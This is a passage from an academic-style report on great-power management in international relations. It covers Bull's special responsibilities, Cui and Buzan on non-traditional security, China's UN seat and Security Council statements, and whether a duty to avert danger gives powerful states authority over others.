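The role of great powers depends on recognition by other states, as Andrew Hurrell stresses in a foreword to a later edition of *The Anarchical Society*, so they must keep earning support. Bull named several conditions for doing so. Great powers cannot spell out the full extent of their special position, because this would cause more resentment than international society could bear. They must avoid conspicuously disorderly acts. They should satisfy some demands for just change, such as those of poor countries for fairer economic treatment. They also need to make partners of strong regional powers that might otherwise oppose them.

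The first condition is worrying because other states can hardly hold a great power to account for a role whose limits it keeps vague. Castlereagh's advice met this condition fully. The Security Council meets it only in part, because the UN Charter names the permanent members but does not mention their influence outside the Council.

By 1980 Bull had concluded that the superpowers were failing the other tests. In "The Great Irresponsibles?", he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were no longer behaving as responsible managers of international society. The title reversed an older hope, which Wight had repeated, that great powers would become "Great Responsibles". During the 1970s the two governments had negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons and eased their rivalry somewhat. But Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and a few days later President Carter asked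 the Senate to postpone its vote on the latest arms treaty.

Bull still believed that great powers have special duties, since he could not otherwise have called them irresponsible for neglecting those duties. But he had become warier of states that claimed to act for everyone. Hoffmann (1986), in *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations*, quotes 1983 lectures in which Bull wanted particular states to seek as wide a consensus as possible and then serve as "local agents of a world common good". In the next sentence, Bull warned that states are notoriously self-serving and that their claims to speak for the whole international community can be "a menace to international order". Hoffmann saw this as an oscillation that Bull never resolved. The warning could also explain why Bull wanted states to seek consensus, since a state that must win wide agreement before it acts has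 less freedom to pass off its own interests as the common good.

### From war to disease and climate

Bull's list is mostly about war. In *Great power management in international society*, Shunji Cui and Barry Buzan (2016) argue that the functions of great power management have changed since the eighteenth century, and that its legitimacy has changed with them. They say the role now extends to "non-traditional security", which covers dangers such as disease and climate change that do not come from foreign armies. On their account, a state that keeps the military balance but ignores an epidemic would no longer meet every expectation of a great power, though it might once have.

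In *Securitization and the Merger of Great Power Management and Global Governance*, Cui and Buzan (2019) use the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015 as their test case. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and the Security Council declared it a threat to international peace and security. The United States announced that it would send up to 3,000 troops, who built treatment centres and moved supplies, and China sent medical teams. Cui and Buzan find a division of labour in which great powers supplied resources quickly, international organisations provided coordination and legitimacy, and private groups such as Médecins Sans Frontières contributed specialists and local knowledge. Cui and Buzan think that treating the epidemic as a security problem overcame aid workers' usual reluctance to cooperate with foreign armies.

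In this version of the role, great powers mainly provide help, and weaker states give up much less. Liberia's president had asked Washington for assistance, so the American soldiers arrived with the country's consent. The other great powers also lost nothing when one of them built a clinic.

But Ebola was a favourable case, because the great powers had little to quarrel about and the worst of the epidemic stayed far from their own populations. When Covid-19 spread in 2020, the United States and China blamed each other, and the Security Council took until July to pass a resolution calling for ceasefires during the pandemic. Climate change is harder still, because it requires more change at home than sending doctors abroad does. A great power's main duty there is to stop contributing to the problem by cutting its own emissions, which are among the largest in the world.

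### Are the managers the problem?

Waltz explained great-power management without appealing to rights or recognition. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that a very large state has a big stake in the whole system and enough strength to affect it, so it has its own reasons to take on the burden of keeping the system stable. The owner of most of the ships in a harbour might pay for a lighthouse for similar reasons, even if the other owners contributed nothing. Waltz thought that a few great powers would manage the system better than many, and that two would do best.

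Waltz's account explains why some states can manage international order and others can't. It is less helpful on why weaker states cooperate, which matters because a great power that has to compel every one of them will find management a drain on its resources. Waltz and Bull also disagree about a strong state that does nothing. Waltz would say it has decided that the benefits don't justify the burden, while Bull would say it has neglected a duty and given other states grounds for complaint.

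Astrov accepts that Bull meant something more than material strength but doubts that Bull managed to describe it. Astrov argues that management is indistinguishable from the balance of power in Bull's account of great powers' relations with each other, and that international society looks just like the realists' world, in which the strong do what they can, in his account of their relations with weaker states.

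The first part of this criticism seems too strong. A balance can arise from rivalry without anyone intending it, whereas the powers that met over Belgium were deliberately trying to preserve one. Little (2006), in *The Balance of Power and Great Power Management*, finds that the two institutions depend on each other in Bull's analysis. Bull gave priority to the balance, but Little argues that on Bull's evidence it would neither emerge nor last without great powers that have an established role. The two institutions can depend on each other and still be distinct. The second part of Astrov's criticism is harder to answer, because Bull's account of preponderance gives weaker states few ways to object.

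Astrov instead reads management as a form of government. He draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how European states, from the seventeenth century onwards, took an interest in how well other states governed themselves, since one badly run state could upset the balance for all. This kind of management uses standards, advice and expertise to guide governments that remain formally free. It also requires deciding who can be trusted with that freedom, which Astrov considers a political decision even when it is described in technical language. Private organisations can take part in this management by defining the world's problems and leaving states to deal with them. In a dissertation on China's place in Western ideas of world government, Viktor Friedmann similarly suggests that a liberal order might not accept the authority of great powers but could still be compatible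 with great power management as a way of administering the world.

Whether great-power management amounts to government depends a good deal on which states are being managed. Governments can enforce their decisions, while managers often can't. Castlereagh insisted on this difference when he refused to supervise other states' internal affairs, and in 1914 the Concert could not even bring its own members to a conference. But it could command weaker states, as it did the Belgians and the Dutch.

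A blunter criticism is that great powers cause most of the disorder they claim to prevent. They fought the two world wars and built the largest nuclear arsenals. Cui and Buzan report that writers on global governance, who emphasise smaller states and international organisations, tend to see great powers as more part of the problem than the solution. But the political scientist Carsten Holbraad, whom Hast quotes, called them potential wreckers as well as "great responsibles". Joseph Camilleri's forum *Contemporary Great Power Relations* likewise starts from their ability to both foment and reduce instability.

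Robert Jackson argues in *The Global Covenant* (2000) that great powers have a special responsibility for peace because they can do the most harm and the most good. He also denies that talk of responsibility is only a cover for self-interest, since states that recognised nothing beyond their own desires and power would not need to justify themselves. The fact that great powers do justify themselves shows that they care what others think, but it doesn't show that they behave better as a result.

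Jackson's first point supports restraint by great powers more than it supports their authority over other states. If great powers are dangerous because of what they alone can do, their most urgent duty is to control themselves and each other. The United States and the Soviet Union could set up a hotline or agree to limit their missiles without giving orders to anyone else. A sphere of influence or a condominium, however, requires power over other states, and the danger that great powers pose to one another does not by itself justify that power.

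## How a claimed responsibility becomes a recognised one

A strong state can often force others to obey, but not to accept that it has a right to lead. The fullest account of how they come to accept this is *Special Responsibilities* (2012), by Mlada Bukovansky, Ian Clark, Robyn Eckersley, Richard Price, Christian Reus-Smit and Nicholas Wheeler. Clark and Reus-Smit outlined the argument in a talk at the University of Oxford while finishing the book. They had noticed that diplomats and scholars of very different schools, even the realist Waltz, spoke of special responsibilities, but that nobody had studied the idea closely.

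The six authors tie responsibility to accountability and distinguish several kinds of responsibility. A positive responsibility requires a state to act, while a negative one requires it to hold back. A historical responsibility concerns past events, such as Saddam Hussein's gassing of the Kurds, while a prospective one concerns what a state should do from now on. Some responsibilities rest on law and others only on social norms. A government may accept one kind and refuse another, for instance by agreeing to help clean up a polluted sea without admitting that it had polluted it.

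### From a shared problem to a role

On this theory, special responsibilities arise when states share a problem that neither power politics nor sovereign equality can solve. Under power politics the strong do as they like, while under sovereign equality every state has the same duties and the same say. When neither works, states may assign particular duties to particular states, which puts the power of strong states to a common use and sets some limits on it.

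Clark's example is collective security, the idea behind the League of Nations that all members would defend any member under attack. If everyone is responsible for security, it is unclear who has to provide it. In practice only the great powers could, because the other members were too weak to keep that promise. Clark and his colleagues traced the phrase "special responsibilities" to the years between the world wars, when governments began to write it into treaties.

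Once states see the problem, one of them may claim a role in solving it, or some may try to assign a role to another. At a press conference with President Hu Jintao in China in November 2009, Barack Obama named nuclear proliferation, climate change and recovery from the financial crisis as problems that neither country could solve alone. He welcomed a greater part for China, "a role in which a growing economy is joined by growing responsibilities". Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012), in their *Introduction*, point out that Obama assumed responsibilities grow with resources and was trying to reallocate them accordingly. Such an offer is partly a request to share the burden, so the state that receives it may not be grateful.

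The claim or offer has little effect until other states accept it, either in a treaty or simply by arranging their own policies around it. Rights then follow, since a state can hardly carry out a duty without some freedom to act. Reus-Smit described a responsibility as a licence to act in a certain way, or to hold back, and thought responsibilities with the most useful rights often bring the most esteem. A state with such a licence has more power than its army and wealth alone would give it. Other states therefore have good reason to dispute who should hold the role, how far it extends and whether the holder has done what it promised.

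The history of the dollar illustrates the whole sequence. In the 1930s governments devalued their currencies against one another and retreated into rival trading blocs. At the Bretton Woods conference of 1944 they agreed to keep exchange rates fixed. The United States, which owned most of the world's monetary gold, took on the duty of giving foreign governments an ounce of gold for every 35 dollars they presented, which no other country could have done. Other governments accepted this role by fixing their currencies to the dollar and keeping dollars in reserve. In return, the United States gained the advantage of paying its foreign bills in money it issued itself.

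By the 1960s a French finance minister was calling this an "exorbitant privilege", and France was exchanging its dollars for gold. In August 1971, without consulting other governments, President Nixon ended the US promise to exchange their dollars for gold. Those governments continued to hold dollars because no other currency could easily replace the dollar, so the United States kept much of the privilege after dropping the duty.

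### A separate allocation for each problem

Clark and Reus-Smit think that a single set of great powers with one set of duties fits only a simple international order, in which few kinds of actors matter, they depend little on one another, and they have few tasks in common. In a more complex order, they expect each problem to have its own allocation of responsibilities. Different problems call for different resources. Nuclear weapons, for example, do not help a government rescue a bank.

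*Special Responsibilities* tests this on nuclear weapons, climate change and finance. Treaties on the first two give different duties to different groups of countries, while in finance it has become hard to say who is responsible. According to Walt's review, the book gives several reasons why the American role has weakened since Bretton Woods. The American economy has become less dominant, and governments have left more to markets, private firms and informal networks of officials.

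During the financial crisis of 2008, the United States still played much of its old role. Its central bank, the Federal Reserve, offered dollar loans to fourteen foreign central banks, and most of them borrowed to help domestic banks that were running short of dollars. The United States acted much as a state with a special responsibility would. But no treaty required the Federal Reserve to lend, it chose the fourteen itself, and the countries it left out had no body to appeal to.

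If this account is right, a state whose special responsibility is accepted in one field can't assume it will be accepted in another. Governments that trust the United States to supply dollars in a crisis have not thereby agreed to let it decide which technologies they may develop.

### Recognition from peers and from weaker states

Great powers need recognition from one another and from other states, two relationships that Clark distinguished in *Towards an English School Theory of Hegemony* (2009). In the "horizontal concert", great powers accept one another and agree on how to deal with common problems. In the "vertical hierarchy", they guide the other states and are supposed to represent those states' wishes.

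Other great powers may recognise a state's special role when the smaller states affected do not, and the reverse can also happen. When Churchill and Stalin divided up the Balkans in 1944, each accepted the other's role, but the Greeks and Romanians had accepted neither. Both kinds of recognition matter to Bukovansky and colleagues, who hold that special responsibilities come partly from a state's peers and are partly owed to them. A great power without equals has no peers with which to negotiate such responsibilities.

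In *World Order and Hegemony as an Institution of International Society*, a speech given in Ankara, Clark (2008) put the American share at about a quarter of the world's economic activity and half of its military spending. He called this superiority "primacy" and kept the word "hegemony" for a status that other states bestow in return for special responsibilities. Bull's usage was almost the reverse, with "primacy" meaning leadership that others accept. Clark worried that the United States had primacy after the Cold War but had failed to turn it into hegemony. He wanted other governments to help it do so, because problems such as climate change could not wait for a more even distribution of power.

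States may also recognise a leader only within a limited group. According to Buzan's 2012 review of *Hegemony in International Society*, a later book by Clark, the United States has mainly been the accepted leader of a coalition, and its claim to lead the whole world is much weaker. Its allies' approval is therefore weak evidence of its standing with everyone else. Clark said in Ankara that governments' approval is no longer enough, since the institutions of international society must now also answer to a wider public.

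Recognition can also become law. In *Great powers and outlaw states*, Simpson (2004) defined legalised hegemony as a society of states with a powerful elite whose superior status minor powers recognise "as a political fact". This recognition creates constitutional privileges, rights and duties, and members of the elite treat one another according to "a rough principle of sovereign equality". The definition covers both of Clark's directions, but it is narrower than the 2012 theory, which also allows for informal roles, roles in a single field and roles held by a single state.

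States sometimes try and fail to widen such privileges. Simpson has since suggested that the doctrine of pre-emptive self-defence might be an attempt to extend legalised hegemony. The broad version of the doctrine, which the United States set out in 2002, would let a state attack before a threat was imminent. Few other governments accepted it, so it remained a claimed privilege.

The phrase "as a political fact" is the weak point in Simpson's definition. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection also recognises its superior status as a fact, and the scholar Ken Booth has compared the society of states to a global protection racket. At the other extreme, the German jurist Heinrich Triepel wrote in 1938 that hegemony exists where a feeling of oppression has given way to one of "joyful subordination", which few governments can ever have felt. Most recognition probably falls between these extremes,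 where a weaker state would prefer a different arrangement but sees enough benefit in this one to accept it.

Even formal consent can be misleading evidence of recognition. *Great Power Management* (Astrov, 2016) quotes Castlereagh's advice on handling the smaller states at Vienna. The great powers would obtain "a sort of sanction" for what they were determined to do anyway, and the smaller states "cannot well withhold" it. A treaty with many signatures is better evidence of recognition if the signatories could have refused or managed to change its terms.

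### China before and after 1949

China has been on both sides of this problem. In *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility*, Loke asks who has a claimed responsibility, to whom they owe it, what it covers and why they should have it. Loke then compares the Nationalist government of the 1940s with the communist government that replaced it on the mainland in 1949.

During the Second World War, China was poor and Japan occupied much of it, but President Roosevelt wanted it to be one of "Four Policemen" who would keep the peace, along with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. He expected China to check Japan, balance the Soviet Union and steady the rest of Asia. The Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had already told the Chinese public in 1940 that their responsibility extended to "the fate of East Asia and the world". Churchill thought it "quite untrue" that China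 was a world power equal to the other three. The Soviet government was also reluctant to treat it as one, but American support was enough to bring China into the group.

In 1944 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China held talks at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, on the design of the United Nations. The Chinese Nationalists proposed more attention to racial equality, justice and international law, and heavier duties for the great powers than the United States wanted. But their delegation did not press its case, partly because it feared that arguing with the United States, its sponsor, would endanger China's new status, and partly because the other three had already finished their own round of talks.

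The communist government also claimed a special responsibility, but a very different one. It thought it had a duty to the Third World to support revolution and resist domination by the great powers. The United States, which had promoted China in the 1940s, spent two decades keeping the new government out of the UN. Some of its closest allies disagreed. In 1966, Canada proposed giving Beijing the seat on the Security Council and leaving the Nationalists, who had retreated to Taiwan, in the General Assembly. Support for Beijing also grew among developing countries, particularly after China tested an atomic bomb in 1964.

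On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the communist government by 76 votes to 35. The new delegation repeated its opposition to imperialism in its first speeches there. Loke finds that entry into the UN hardly changed what Beijing thought its responsibilities were. States can apparently agree that a government belongs among the great powers while disagreeing about what great powers ought to do.

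Military strength alone can't explain this history, because the weaker government had the seat from the start and the stronger one waited 22 years for it. Other states' views clearly counted for something, since the United States voted against the 1971 resolution and lost. That vote counts against a reply a realist might make, that American interests decided the matter both times and that by 1971 Washington wanted Beijing's help against the Soviet Union. The case is limited, however, because the UN Charter already gave a permanent seat to "China", so the Assembly only had to decide which government should fill it, not whether China deserved one.

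### What three rising powers told the Security Council

In a more recent study, *Rising Powers, Responsibility, and International Society*, Gaskarth (2017) examined what Brazil, China and India said in the Security Council between January 2011 and January 2016, a period that included the Arab uprisings and the wars in Libya and Syria. He looked for words such as "accountable" and "obliged", for terms like "guardian" that suggest a responsible identity, and for descriptions of conduct as dutiful or reckless. He found 245 statements and interpreted them individually instead of testing them statistically. China sat on the Council throughout. Brazil's elected term ended in 2011 and India's in 2012, but both often spoke by invitation in later debates.

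The three governments agreed that the Council has the primary responsibility for peace and security, and that a hasty resort to force is irresponsible. They also wanted the Council to leave non-military problems to other bodies. China said that the Council lacked the expertise and the means to deal with climate change, and that the issue belonged under the UN's climate convention. Gaskarth observes that this suited China, which counted as a developing country with lighter duties under the convention but might have had to take on more as a permanent member of the Council. This fits the claim by Bukovansky and colleagues that responsibilities are allocated differently from issue to issue, and suggests that governments will try to move an issue to the forum where their duties are lightest.

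China, India and Brazil differed in how precisely they described their own contributions. China mentioned the "international community" at least 227 times and said 48 times that it "supports" some policy, usually without saying what it would do. India told the Security Council in 2014 that it had sent more than 170,000 troops to 43 of the UN's 64 peacekeeping operations. Brazil mentioned its eleven observers in Syria. India and Brazil also argued that the Council's outdated membership made it less legitimate, a subject on which China said little.

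China became more specific about its responsibilities when others criticised it. In October 2011 and February 2012 it joined Russia in vetoing resolutions on Syria, and after the second veto Britain, the United States and several elected members objected strongly. In March China announced 2 million dollars in emergency aid for Syrians and said that, as a permanent member, it was ready to "shoulder its full responsibilities". It cast a third veto in July. The British representative said that Russia and China had "failed in their responsibilities", and China replied that it had no self-interest in Syria and that outsiders should not impose a future on the country.

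Here China faced criticism from other great powers and weaker states together, and it evidently felt that it had to answer. It only changed its language and gave a modest sum. It did not change its vote, and the other members had no means of making it do so.

Gaskarth concludes that Brazil and India had a more coherent idea of responsibility than China, and that China risked becoming what Bull called a "great irresponsible". He credits Brazil with proposing "responsibility while protecting", the idea that force is sometimes necessary to protect civilians but that those who use it should be subject to legal and political controls. Brazil later stopped promoting it. China, by contrast, told the Council in 2013 that it opposed the use of force in international relations, although its defence budget had grown by an average of 12.9 per cent a year between 1989 and 2010.

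This verdict depends on the English School assumption that a society of states needs someone willing to use force to uphold its rules. Readers who think a great power's main duty is restraint may judge China less harshly, and Gaskarth admits that some would prefer its record to what he calls the "erratic resort to military action" of members such as the United States. His method also can't reveal private motives, because diplomats choose their words for an audience. It is better at showing which justifications governments expect others to accept, and a government that seeks recognition has to justify itself publicly.

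### Is self-interest enough?

Walt, a realist, doubted that the idea of special responsibility explains much. He thought the book's cases supported realism more than its authors acknowledged, because strong states had taken on burdens when it suited them and, on climate change, short-term self-interest had prevailed over any wider sense of duty. He concluded that cooperation is most likely when the most powerful states see that providing a common good is in their own narrow interest.

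Walt also complained that the book contains no hypotheses or "if–then" statements and few clear claims about causes. The book says that responsibilities "condition" or "structure" power, which often leaves it unclear what is supposed to cause what. He argued that it therefore can't identify the conditions under which states would manage a problem better.

The best reply to the first objection is that self-interest explains why a state offers to take on a role, but not why others accept the offer. The United States had an interest in foreigners holding dollars in both 1950 and 1965, but over those years France's willingness to accept the arrangement changed, as did the cost to the United States of maintaining it. Self-interest is also compatible with responsibility. A surgeon who operates for money still has duties to the patient, who can complain if the surgeon neglects them. The book's *Conclusion*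 (2012) similarly insists that "special responsibility" is more than a euphemism for American authority, because governments use the term to single out particular problems and to set guidelines for the legitimate use of power.

This reply doesn't resolve Walt's problem that interest and duty are hard to tell apart when both require the same thing. Cases in which the two conflict are the most useful, and in them states have often chosen their interests, as the United States did in 1971.

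Walt's second objection is a fair criticism of the book, but others can supply the missing hypotheses. If acceptance matters, a state should lose influence when others withdraw their acceptance, even if it is as strong as before. Its influence should also vary between fields more than its overall strength would predict. *The absence of great power responsibility in global environmental politics* gives three reasons why no norm of great-power responsibility has developed for the environment: the great powers are not the same countries as those that matter most for the environment, environmental action is only weakly linked to maintaining international order, and the duty comes with no special rights.

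Each reason can be turned into a prediction. States should be more likely to recognise a great-power responsibility where the strongest states are also the ones that matter most to the problem, where neglecting the problem would threaten international order, and where the holders can expect some right in return. These predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, as Walt asked, but they come from a single field, and testing them would require comparisons across many others.

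### Where the five questions come from

The five questions for telling a special responsibility from a claimed privilege draw on several of these writers, but the set was put together for this report. The American promise to exchange dollars for gold shows how each question works.

1. What is the duty? This is Loke's question of what a responsibility covers. The American duty was unusually clear, since any foreign government could find out whether it would receive an ounce of gold for 35 dollars.
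2. Who granted it? Loke asks whether a state claimed its responsibility or others assigned it, and warns that different groups may give different answers. Clark's two directions identify the main groups, which are peers and weaker states. Most of the governments at Bretton Woods accepted the dollar's role, but the Soviet Union never joined the system.
3. What rights come with it? Bull paired special duties with special rights, and Simpson's definition adds that the law may turn such rights into constitutional privileges. The main American advantage, paying foreign bills in its own currency, was a consequence of the system more than a right that anyone had written down.
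4. To whom does the holder answer? This comes from the link that Bukovansky and colleagues make between responsibility and accountability. It differs from Loke's question of to whom a state owes its duty, just as parents owe care to a child but may have to answer to a court. Foreign governments could hold the United States to account by demanding gold, as France did, but only for as long as it agreed to pay.
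5. How can it change? Bukovansky and colleagues expect states to keep fighting over any allocation, so it matters whether they have an agreed way to revise it. The United States changed this one alone in 1971, and the other members of the International Monetary Fund rewrote their rules to match several years later.

The list leaves out Loke's remaining question, why a state should have the responsibility. A government that wants a privilege can nearly always give a reason for it, and even a good reason does not show that anyone else has agreed.

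## Whether a duty to act gives a right to command other states

Faced with a grave enough danger, a powerful state might claim that it needs nobody's agreement to take charge. It could argue as follows:

1. The states with the greatest power over a grave danger have a special duty to avert it.
2. They cannot avert it without controlling what other states do.
3. Whoever has a duty has a right to the means necessary for carrying it out.

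Therefore, these states may direct the others.

If this argument works, weaker states must obey whether or not they agreed to, and the rule that most obligations need a state's consent no longer protects them. It also no longer matters who gave the great powers this role, because the role is supposed to arise from the danger.

### Grounds for a special duty

Jackson bases the duty in premise 1 on what great powers can do, for good or ill. The American scholar Inis Claude also started from their power when he wrote on great-power responsibilities in 1986. This makes some sense, since a state that can't affect an outcome can hardly have a duty to change it. As *Great Power Great Responsibility* points out, nobody was to blame for the 2011 earthquake off Japan, because nobody had the power to stop it. But a duty also requires some further reason to use the power. The same work notes that people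 can talk all day or strangle a passer-by, and have no responsibility to do either.

The British philosopher David Miller looks for that reason in a state's connections to the people in trouble. His theory concerns remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right. In a thesis on Miller's work, Dzah lists six connections that count: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility, benefit, capacity and community. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, distinguishes causal responsibility, which only requires contributing to someone's situation, from outcome responsibility, where the result counts to the agent's credit or debit. If a landslide in one country blocks a river and floods its neighbour, the connection is merely causal. If the government opens a dam to save its own towns and floods the neighbour, it has outcome responsibility,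 even if it had no better choice.

Suppose a factory in a poor country poisons a river, and only a rich country downstream has the equipment to clean it. Under Miller's theory, the rich country could have the duty to clean the river because it has the capacity, which would help the people who drink the water. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that states that caused the suffering and are to blame for it may then escape the duty to remedy it. States could partly meet this objection by having the rich country clean the river and the poor one repay what it can. It is harder to answer Brooks's other objection, that no international mechanism ensures that states with a duty to help do so, or that those to blame are held accountable.

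In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that if one person's interests are vulnerable to another's choices, the second has a special responsibility to protect them, and that this responsibility grows with the power to affect them. This explains why the only strong swimmer on a beach has a duty to a drowning stranger. *Special Responsibilities* draws on Goodin too. Vulnerability seems the best of these grounds for premise 1, because it explains why power matters and applies before any harm has happened. But Goodin also worried that relationships in which one side controls something the other badly needs invite exploitation. A state that protects others by taking command of them makes them more dependent on it, so this ground for the duty is also a reason to be wary of the conclusion.

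International law has applied a version of premise 1 to genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia sued Serbia, and the International Court of Justice (2007) found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, though not that it had committed the genocide or been complicit in it. Every party to the Genocide Convention has that duty, but how much a state must do depends first on its capacity to influence the people involved, which depends on factors such as distance and political links. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the Yugoslav government in Belgrade had influence over the Bosnian Serbs unlike that of any other party, because of their political, military and financial ties, but it did nothing and claimed that it was powerless.

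The United States was far stronger than Yugoslavia, but it had no such ties to the killers. A special duty can therefore fall on a middling state with such ties, and does not always fall on a great power. The judges also said they were not setting a general rule for every duty of prevention, so a state that wants to extend their reasoning to other dangers has to argue for it.

### Restraint, warning, assistance and enforcement

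A state's duty to avert a danger may be a duty to restrain itself, to warn other states, to assist them or to enforce rules against them. These duties require very different things from other states, and Premise 2 is plausible only if averting a danger is a single task.

A state can restrain itself without another state's cooperation or permission, as the United States did in November 1969 when President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. Policing its own companies and laboratories is also self-restraint, since a government already has authority over them. Refusing to sell something abroad is closer to commanding other states, because an embargo can put heavy pressure on its target, but the target has no duty to obey the state that imposes it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not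 breach the customary rule against intervention, although it did violate a treaty between the two countries.

A duty to warn depends mainly on knowing about the danger. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. In the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the judges could not determine who had laid the mines, but they concluded that Albania must have known about them because it watched the strait closely and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the coast. An Albanian lookout had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned them. The Court held that Albania should have warned them, partly because of "elementary considerations of humanity". Albania was among the weakest states in Europe, and its duty came from what it knew about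 its own waters. It could have met that duty by signalling the ships, which would have remained free to ignore the warning.

A state must consent to receive assistance, but it does not have to obey the donor. The campaign against smallpox is a good test of this, because the virus could have spread again from any country where it survived. From 1958 the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, the United States sent money and epidemiologists, and the World Health Organization coordinated the work. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Vaccinators in India sometimes used force on villagers, but they worked with the Indian authorities, and no foreign government claimed the right to give India orders. Assistance does start to become control if the donor attaches conditions, especially when nobody else has the medicine.

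Only enforcement requires control over other states. It includes inspecting a country without its permission, seizing its ships and using armed force to make it stop something. A defender of premise 2 can correctly reply that restraint, warnings and help all fail against a government that understands the danger and persists anyway. Had one government refused to admit any vaccinators, whatever others offered, the rest of the world would have had to live with the virus or force its way in. But a great power can't assume it faces such a case before it has tried the other duties, and one that neglects its own restraint is in a poor position to claim that only enforcement remains.

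Even enforcement may need less authority than a right to direct other states, which would include making rules for them. A state may try to hold another to a rule that both have accepted, as when the Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm under powers that Iraq had acknowledged by joining the UN.

### Does a duty bring a right to the means?

Premise 3 has a long history. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that whoever has a right to the end has a right to the means, and he used this to justify the sovereign's wide powers over its subjects. Modern law has a milder version. In the 1949 advisory opinion that let the UN bring a claim against a non-member, the International Court reasoned that the organisation must have the powers essential to its duties, even if the Charter did not list them.

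In both cases, however, somebody had granted the role first. Hobbes's subjects agreed with one another to authorise the sovereign, and the UN's members gave it its duties by treaty. When people create an office, it is reasonable to infer that they also intend it to have the powers it needs, but this inference is not possible if nobody created the office.

A duty can exist without a right to coerce. In a medical example, a doctor has a duty to save a patient with a very rare blood type, and only one other person in town shares it. The doctor may explain the situation to that person, plead with them and offer to pay for their time, but may not tie them down and take the blood. This is true even though the patient needs the blood and the donor may be wrong to refuse.

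Premise 3 seems convincing partly because the word "right" has several meanings, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in 1913. A person has a liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it, a claim if someone else owes them a duty, and a power if they can change other people's legal position, for example by giving them new duties. The doctor has a liberty to treat the patient and a claim that bystanders not obstruct the treatment, but no power to create a duty to give blood. Directing other states means exercising a power in this sense. A special duty may well bring liberties and some claims, but the argument works only if it also brings powers.

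The duty to prevent genocide is about as serious as any in international law, yet it gives states no extra right to coerce others. The International Court of Justice said that a state must use all means reasonably available to it, but also that every state "may only act within the limits permitted by international law". The duty is one of conduct, so a state that does what it lawfully can has met it even if the killing continues. But a state cannot justify doing nothing by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. *Separate opinion of Judge Ranjeva*, from the same case, considers how much discretion this leaves and concludes that passivity or indifference breaches the duty.

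A drawback of this approach is that a state may fulfil its duty and still not prevent the disaster, if the only means that would work are unlawful. Anyone who finds that intolerable has to show that great powers could have authority over other states for some reason other than their own duty to act.

### Raz and the case for authority without consent

Many philosophers have looked for such a reason in the work of Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people it directs. It has two main conditions, neither of which mentions consent. First, the subjects must conform better to the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority's directives than if they try to act on those reasons directly. Second, getting the matter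 right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Raz also thought that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects, and that the subjects should let a directive replace their own weighing of those reasons.

Suppose a small country without a suitable laboratory faces an unfamiliar epidemic. A stronger state identifies the virus and tells the country to close two border crossings for a month. The instruction meets Raz's first condition if complying would protect the country's people and its neighbours better than guessing would. It probably also meets the second, since few peoples care deeply about deciding for themselves which crossings stay open during an epidemic. But peoples do care who governs them, so an order to replace the health minister would fail the second condition even if the minister were incompetent. Nor could the stronger state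 use its position to demand a trade concession, because the small country has no reason of its own to grant one.

This is a better case for great-power authority than premise 3, because it depends on what the weaker states gain. It also offers a reply to those who think that obedience always sacrifices independence. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets Raz against Robert Wolff, who held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. On Raz's account, people can use their own reason to see that somebody else's judgment is more reliable. Likewise, a government that follows a foreign laboratory's advice in an epidemic is still thinking for itself.

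The resulting authority is much narrower than a great power might want. Raz thought the scope of authority varies with the person and the matter, so an expert in drugs might have no reason to follow the government on drug safety but still have reason to follow it on traffic. Similarly, a state with excellent laboratories would owe less deference in an epidemic than a state with none. The best directives might also come from an international body. Raz did think that political authority requires effective power, because there is little point in following instructions meant to coordinate people if everyone else ignores them. This somewhat helps the great powers' case, but strength is only one of several qualifications.

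Cyr (2015), in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, examines authority in a world of roughly equal individuals who belong to several collective agencies at once. This complicates the case of states, because the citizens of the small country already have a government and perhaps a regional health agency. To have authority over them, the great power would have to give better directives than these institutions do, not just better ones than the citizens could work out alone. Otherwise it would only add another set of orders.

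A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to decide whether the conditions hold. A great power would usually say that they do, and it has an interest in exaggerating both the danger and its own competence. Raz may be right about what justifies authority, but his test would be a bad one for powerful states to apply to themselves. Consent is useful as evidence, because a government that can see it would do better by following has a reason to agree. Its refusal is therefore some sign that the benefit is doubtful, though an imperfect one, since rulers may refuse out of pride or to protect their position while their people suffer for it.

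Emergencies make this evidence harder to get. A virus can cross a continent in weeks, whereas a treaty may take years to negotiate, and one government's refusal could lead to millions of deaths in countries that have no say in its decisions. The philosopher David Estlund imagines a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger has never agreed to obey, but refusing would be wrong, and Estlund thinks a wrongful refusal does not release the passenger from the attendant's authority.

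Consent protects people's ability to run their own affairs, so its absence is a weak reason for letting a disaster destroy that ability for everyone. But the attendant is in an unusually good position to give orders. The passengers can all see the danger, the attendant is trained and has no rival interest, and the authority ends when everyone is safe. A state that gave a brief, specific instruction under similar conditions would have a good claim to obedience. Those conditions, particularly the absence of a rival interest, rarely hold between states.

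### The plea of necessity

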